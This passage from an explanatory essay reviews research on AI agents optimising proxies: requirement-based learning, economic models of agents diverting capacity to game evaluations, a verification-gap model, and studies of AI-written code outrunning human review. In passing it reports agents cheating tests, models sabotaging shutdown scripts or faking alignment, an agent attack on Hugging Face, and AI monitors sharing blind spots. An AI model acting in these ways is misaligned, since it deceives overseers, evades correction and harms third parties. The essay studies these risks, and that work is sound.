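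The comparison also overstates how well every penalty works, because the researchers used V to choose the best strength. The theory suggests a strength based on r, which a developer can estimate by measuring V on the reference policy's behaviour. If P and V share measurement errors, the estimate of r will be too high and the penalty too weak. The bound also fails if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does.

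KL penalties, quantilizers and correlated proxies all keep the agent close to behaviour that someone already trusts. This suits a hospital that wants somewhat better dosing, but it suits a laboratory less well if it wants a discovery that its current methods would almost never produce.

### Many requirements instead of one proxy

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single proxy with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement specifies a range of situations, a loss that measures how badly the system does in them, and the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement for a self-driving car might be to imitate human drivers reasonably well on ordinary roads. Another might be to stop fully at stop signs, which many people roll through, and a third might be to avoid collisions in a set of dangerous situations.

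Once the car meets the imitation requirement, better imitation brings no further reward, so it cannot compensate for hitting obstacles. Dangerous situations can also be given a lot of weight, however rare they are on real roads. But the system has no incentive to do better than the thresholds require.

The framework, called Aligned-PAC learning, treats requirements much as statistics treats examples. It assumes that a large population of requirements represents V well and that developers can draw from it at random. They train on some requirements and test on others. The paper proves two kinds of result.

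The first concerns testing a finished system. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and developers want to rule out a system that misses more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. They can draw 600 new requirements and test the system on 35 new examples of each, or 21,000 examples. A system that bad would pass all 600 tests at most 5% of the time, however the developers had trained it. A more ambitious aim is to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training. Halving the error in that estimate takes about four times as many requirements and examples, and the paper proves that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

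The second result, about training, assumes that a single model could meet every requirement with room to spare, and that developers can train a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the requirements. They train a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the previous model did worst on. A system that picks one of these models at random for each task will, on average, meet all the training requirements.

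That guarantee may require training many models. With 600 requirements, 95% confidence and a remaining margin of 0.1, the theorem gives about 30,000 rounds as sufficient, each with its own trained model. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper reports no experiments. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so some of them may fail badly on a requirement.

The theorems do not establish how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones. Testing can reveal a failure to meet new requirements but cannot prevent it. Developers who use the test results to choose between systems also need a fresh set of requirements for the final test, because the chosen system's score is likely to be too high, just as the executive with the highest estimate should expect disappointment.

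Passing the tests does not rule out a rare disaster, because the 1% of requirements that a system may still violate could include the most important one. Random draws also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody put into the population. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that this AI might share blind spots with the system under test.

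## Do markets limit the losses, and who bears them?

A company has a reason to stop its AI agent from pursuing the wrong measure, because the agent wastes the company's own computing power. It has less reason to prevent harm to other firms or the public. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that wages and prices can lead an agent to do more useful work, but only up to a point. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more worried about market pressure, arguing that as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), firms will leave more of its work unchecked because checking it costs so much more than producing it.

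### How wages restrain an AI agent

In Pinter's model, each firm owns an amount A of computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses a of it for useful work and diverts b to a task that raises only its proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The owner knows the agent's aims but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

m × profit(a) + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀), with a + b = A

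Here ψ is the weight on the proxy score, b₀ controls how quickly further diversion stops paying off, and m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after any economy-wide loss. If the agent diverts anything, it does so until

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score.

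The firm then hires workers, who are more productive when they have more useful AI work to build on. If agents everywhere divert more, firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls. The lower wage makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

In Pinter's main numerical example, halving useful AI work in every firm makes one more unit of it 74% more profitable. Most of this increase occurs because useful work has diminishing returns and there is now less of it. The increase would still be 59% if wages stayed the same. The 13% fall in wages accounts for the rest.

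An agent in this model can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. In the example, agents that expect no diversion elsewhere divert nothing when ψ is at most 0.020, because even the first diverted unit would cost too much profit.

All this depends on the agent giving some weight to profit. Pinter suggests it might do so because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. But a coding agent trained only to pass tests has no reason to work differently when engineers' wages fall. Its owner could switch to a better agent, but the economic model does not include competition between AI providers.

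### When a shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter's example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the model, a common loss occurs with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion across all firms and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it. If the loss occurs, everyone keeps only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

The loss reduces profits but not proxy scores, because an agent has already received credit for passing the test. Agents that expect a lot of diversion elsewhere therefore expect useful work to bring less profit, and they divert more themselves. If the loss reduced proxy scores by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

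The feedback can produce several equilibria, which are outcomes where the agents' expectations about total diversion turn out to be correct. With A = 1, ψ = 0.023, b₀ = 0.1, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01, there are three:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Output before any loss (1 = no diversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.92 |
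| 87% | 99% | 2% | 0.66 |

The agents' aims and the technology are the same in every row, and only the expectations differ. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than 35% and kept revising their expectations to match what happened, they would end up at 87%.

These numbers are extreme, because a common loss destroys 99% of income, but they show how a small change in the agents' aims could have a large effect. If ψ rose from 0.023 to 0.028, only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain.

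### How much AI capacity do firms install?

Owners decide how much capacity to install before the agents start work, comparing the cost with the extra profit. Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given because one firm barely affects them. But when all firms expand together, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which lowers people's incomes and further discourages useful work.

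With one sector, firms therefore install too much capacity. In Pinter's example they install 1 unit each, but people would be best off with about 0.86. At 1 unit, adding a little more capacity takes away 0.20 per unit on the model's welfare scale and adds back only 0.14. This does not hold at unstable equilibria like the middle one in the table, where a small increase in capacity would raise welfare.

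It can also fail with two sectors. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices, and consumers use the two together. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises. The return on useful work then rises for the software firms' agents, so they divert less.

In Pinter's numerical example, agents in the first sector divert 61% of their capacity and those in the second only 0.25%. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and raises welfare, while expanding the first does the opposite. A small government charge on capacity therefore raises welfare if it falls on the first sector and lowers it if it falls on the second. The same small charge on both sectors raises welfare in this example and in all 27 variants Pinter tried. The second sector stops being an exception to over-investment if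 consumers can easily replace one good with the other.

Verification has a similar complication. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to reduce the weight ψ. If one firm does this, its agent does more useful work at the going wage. If every firm does, they compete for the same workers, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so diversion falls by less than each owner expected. Without a common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With one, more verification also makes the loss less likely, and the net effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

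Moving a little money from capacity to verification raises welfare in the model. The common risk falls, and useful output stays about the same because better control makes up for the smaller capacity.

### Where the parameter values come from

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to suggest values for the one-sector model for a hypothetical set of 10,000 software firms over one year. With their central values, agents in the model divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium.

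The low diversion comes mostly from the inputs, because the language models estimated how much agents would divert without a common risk, and Pinter's equations add at most 0.13 percentage points to that. The more pessimistic answers give very different results. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied have common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, and Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within one response's ranges. These inputs are opinions from the same kind of systems as those in question, so they are weak evidence of which equilibrium a real economy would be in.

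### Work that costs too much to check

Catalini and colleagues give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the task's difficulty for a machine, K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the quality of the work becomes clear, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task if automation costs less than w. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than B, the most it is willing to pay for verification.

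The cost of verifying work covers more than the time spent reading it, because someone remains responsible for the work until any error comes to light. Suppose w is £50 an hour and S is 5. Verifying a task costs £10 if an error would show up within an hour, but £10,000 if it would take 1,000 hours.

As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but experts do not get faster at checking them and may get slower. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work and nothing replaces the practice, S eventually falls. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend practising halves S in the long run and doubles the cost of verifying every task.

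Some of the unchecked work will meet the measure but not the intent, as when code passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility" and write its amount as

leak = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ is alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. If τ = 0.9, s = 0.6 and L = 100, then 40 units go unchecked, a tenth of those are misaligned, and the leak is 4. If L grows to 1,000 while τ falls to 0.8 and s to 0.3, the leak is 140. The amount of work has grown tenfold and the leak 35-fold.

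The formula assumes that agents are equally well aligned in checked and unchecked work. If τ is an average over all 100 units, 10 of them are misaligned. If an agent misbehaved only in unchecked work, all 10 would go unchecked, and the leak would be 10 instead of 4.

### Does alignment drift?

Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that people have to maintain. In their core model it changes at the rate

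(1 − τ) × T − τ × η × gap

where T is the human time spent on steering and verification, and the gap is the share of tasks that agents can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify, or zero if that is negative. The drift rate η is how quickly a gap erodes alignment. If T and the gap stay constant, alignment settles at

τ = T / (T + η × gap)

With invented values of T = 0.36, η = 0.1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment τ settles at 0.9. Doubling the gap or halving T lowers it to 0.82. If nobody spends any time on oversight and a gap remains, alignment decays towards zero.

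A firm might try to save money by having one AI system check another. If the two share blind spots, the checker will miss many of the errors, and the model represents this by multiplying η by a penalty. With a penalty of 5 and the same gap, τ falls from 0.9 to 0.64. If the firm now counts 90% of the work as verified instead of 60%, the formula gives a leak of 3.6 for L = 100, slightly less than before. But if the AI checker catches nothing, s is still 0.6 and the leak is 14.3.

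Most of this is assumption. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate η, the penalty for AI checking or the form of the equation. They take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and their graphs are illustrations. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script or pretended to be aligned. These experiments show that such behaviour occurs, but not that it increases with the gap. In Gray Swan's tests, newer models generally cheated less than their predecessors even though they were more capable. This gives no support for a high η, but it doesn't refute the drift equation, because models in a test are being checked.

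They also point to the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading briefly wiped out much of the liquidity in American share markets, and to the 2021 failure of the Texas power grid. Both are examples of risk building up while short-term figures looked good. But the Texas failure was mainly about how people had designed an energy market, and neither case provides an estimate of the leak from today's AI agents.

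### Who pays?

When an agent diverts capacity in Pinter's model, the firm's owner loses profit and workers lose wages. Workers receive 40% of output in the main example, so they bear 40% of any fall in it, although they have no control over the agents. In the equilibrium with 87% diversion, wages are about a third lower than with no diversion. A common loss then takes the same proportion of everyone's income, including at firms whose agents diverted no capacity.

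Catalini and colleagues see the main problem as that a firm that skips verification doesn't pay the full cost of failure. Suppose checking a task costs £100 and would prevent a 1% chance of £50,000 in damage. The expected damage is £500, so the check is worth doing. But if the firm pays only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is £50, so it skips the check. On average, the firm saves £50 and everyone else loses £450.

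Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for more of the damage or requiring them to insure against it. In this example, the firm would start checking once it had to pay more than 20% of the damage. A firm with a good record of verification could also charge for taking responsibility. Catalini calls this business "liability as a service" (quoted in Murray, *Seeing real value from AI*).

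Liability works best when somebody can trace the damage to a firm that can afford to pay for it. But a vulnerability may stay hidden until long after the firm responsible has closed. If many firms' agents together caused a loss as large as those in Pinter's model, no single firm or insurer could cover it. A charge on capacity would not require anyone to trace the damage, but a government would have to know which sectors to charge.

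Catalini and colleagues treat verification as the main remedy. Pinter's model appears to disagree, but Pinter's doubts concern adding verification while AI capacity stays the same. Catalini and colleagues would also limit capacity, by letting firms deploy only as much agent work as keeps the leak within a set maximum. With τ = 0.9, s = 0.6 and a maximum leak of 2, firms could deploy 50 units of work, and raising s to 0.8 would let them deploy 100.

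### More code than software

Software is a good place to look for a gap between measured and final output because public records cover several stages of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

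Developers save work in small batches called commits, ask colleagues to accept changes through a pull request, and eventually publish a release. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer. The last column adds autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three types of tool |
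|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of these tools' benefit. AI systems tend to write wordy code, which may explain some of the increase in lines. It does not explain why commits rose so much more than releases, since a commit counts once however long it is. Smaller commits do not explain that gap either, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

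Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide when to publish. If a tool multiplies the output of one stage by G and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, their fitted model multiplies the next stage's output by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the actual 10%. Even an unlimited supply of free code would increase releases by less than 10% if nothing else changed. Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit this one tool's results and describe the exercise as suggestive.

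Hiring more reviewers would turn the extra code into software if the code is good and review is the bottleneck, but it would mainly lead to more rejections if there is a proxy gap and much of the code merely looks productive. The GitHub figures do not show which is true. Releases are also an imperfect measure of V, because one release may contain far more improvements than another, and businesses write much software that never appears on GitHub.

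App store data give more direct evidence of what users want. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. This may be because many of the new apps are poor or because people have limited time to find and try them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations.

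### A company that set a target

Unlike the GitHub study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when an employer made one of these measures a target. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. By April 2026 the average number each active developer opened had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. Comparing developers before and after they adopted AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 50% to AI use.

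The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not appear to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and little changed when the company announced the target. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

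This is good evidence against crude gaming, but weaker evidence about quality, because people can reverse only the mistakes they notice. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. For example, if 4% of changes were faulty at first and people noticed and reversed half of them, the share reversed was 2%. If 8% are now faulty but people notice and reverse only a quarter of them, the share is still 2%.

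He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also do not show when each bug first appeared, so the extra bug fixes might be repairs to new AI-written code.

Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined a collection of pull requests where AI use became traceable in 17% of cases. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from their early 2024 level, including on changes with no sign of AI use. AI-written changes were usually less likely to get a human review, but this difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

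At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many changes went through without human review. If only human review counts as verification, (1 − s)L in Catalini and colleagues' formula also rose about ninefold. The leak would have grown by the same factor if alignment had stayed the same. It would not have grown if AI-written changes were misaligned a ninth as often, or if the automated reviewers caught the additional misaligned changes. The company will pay for some of any hidden faults through later repairs, and the businesses that use its software may pay for the rest.
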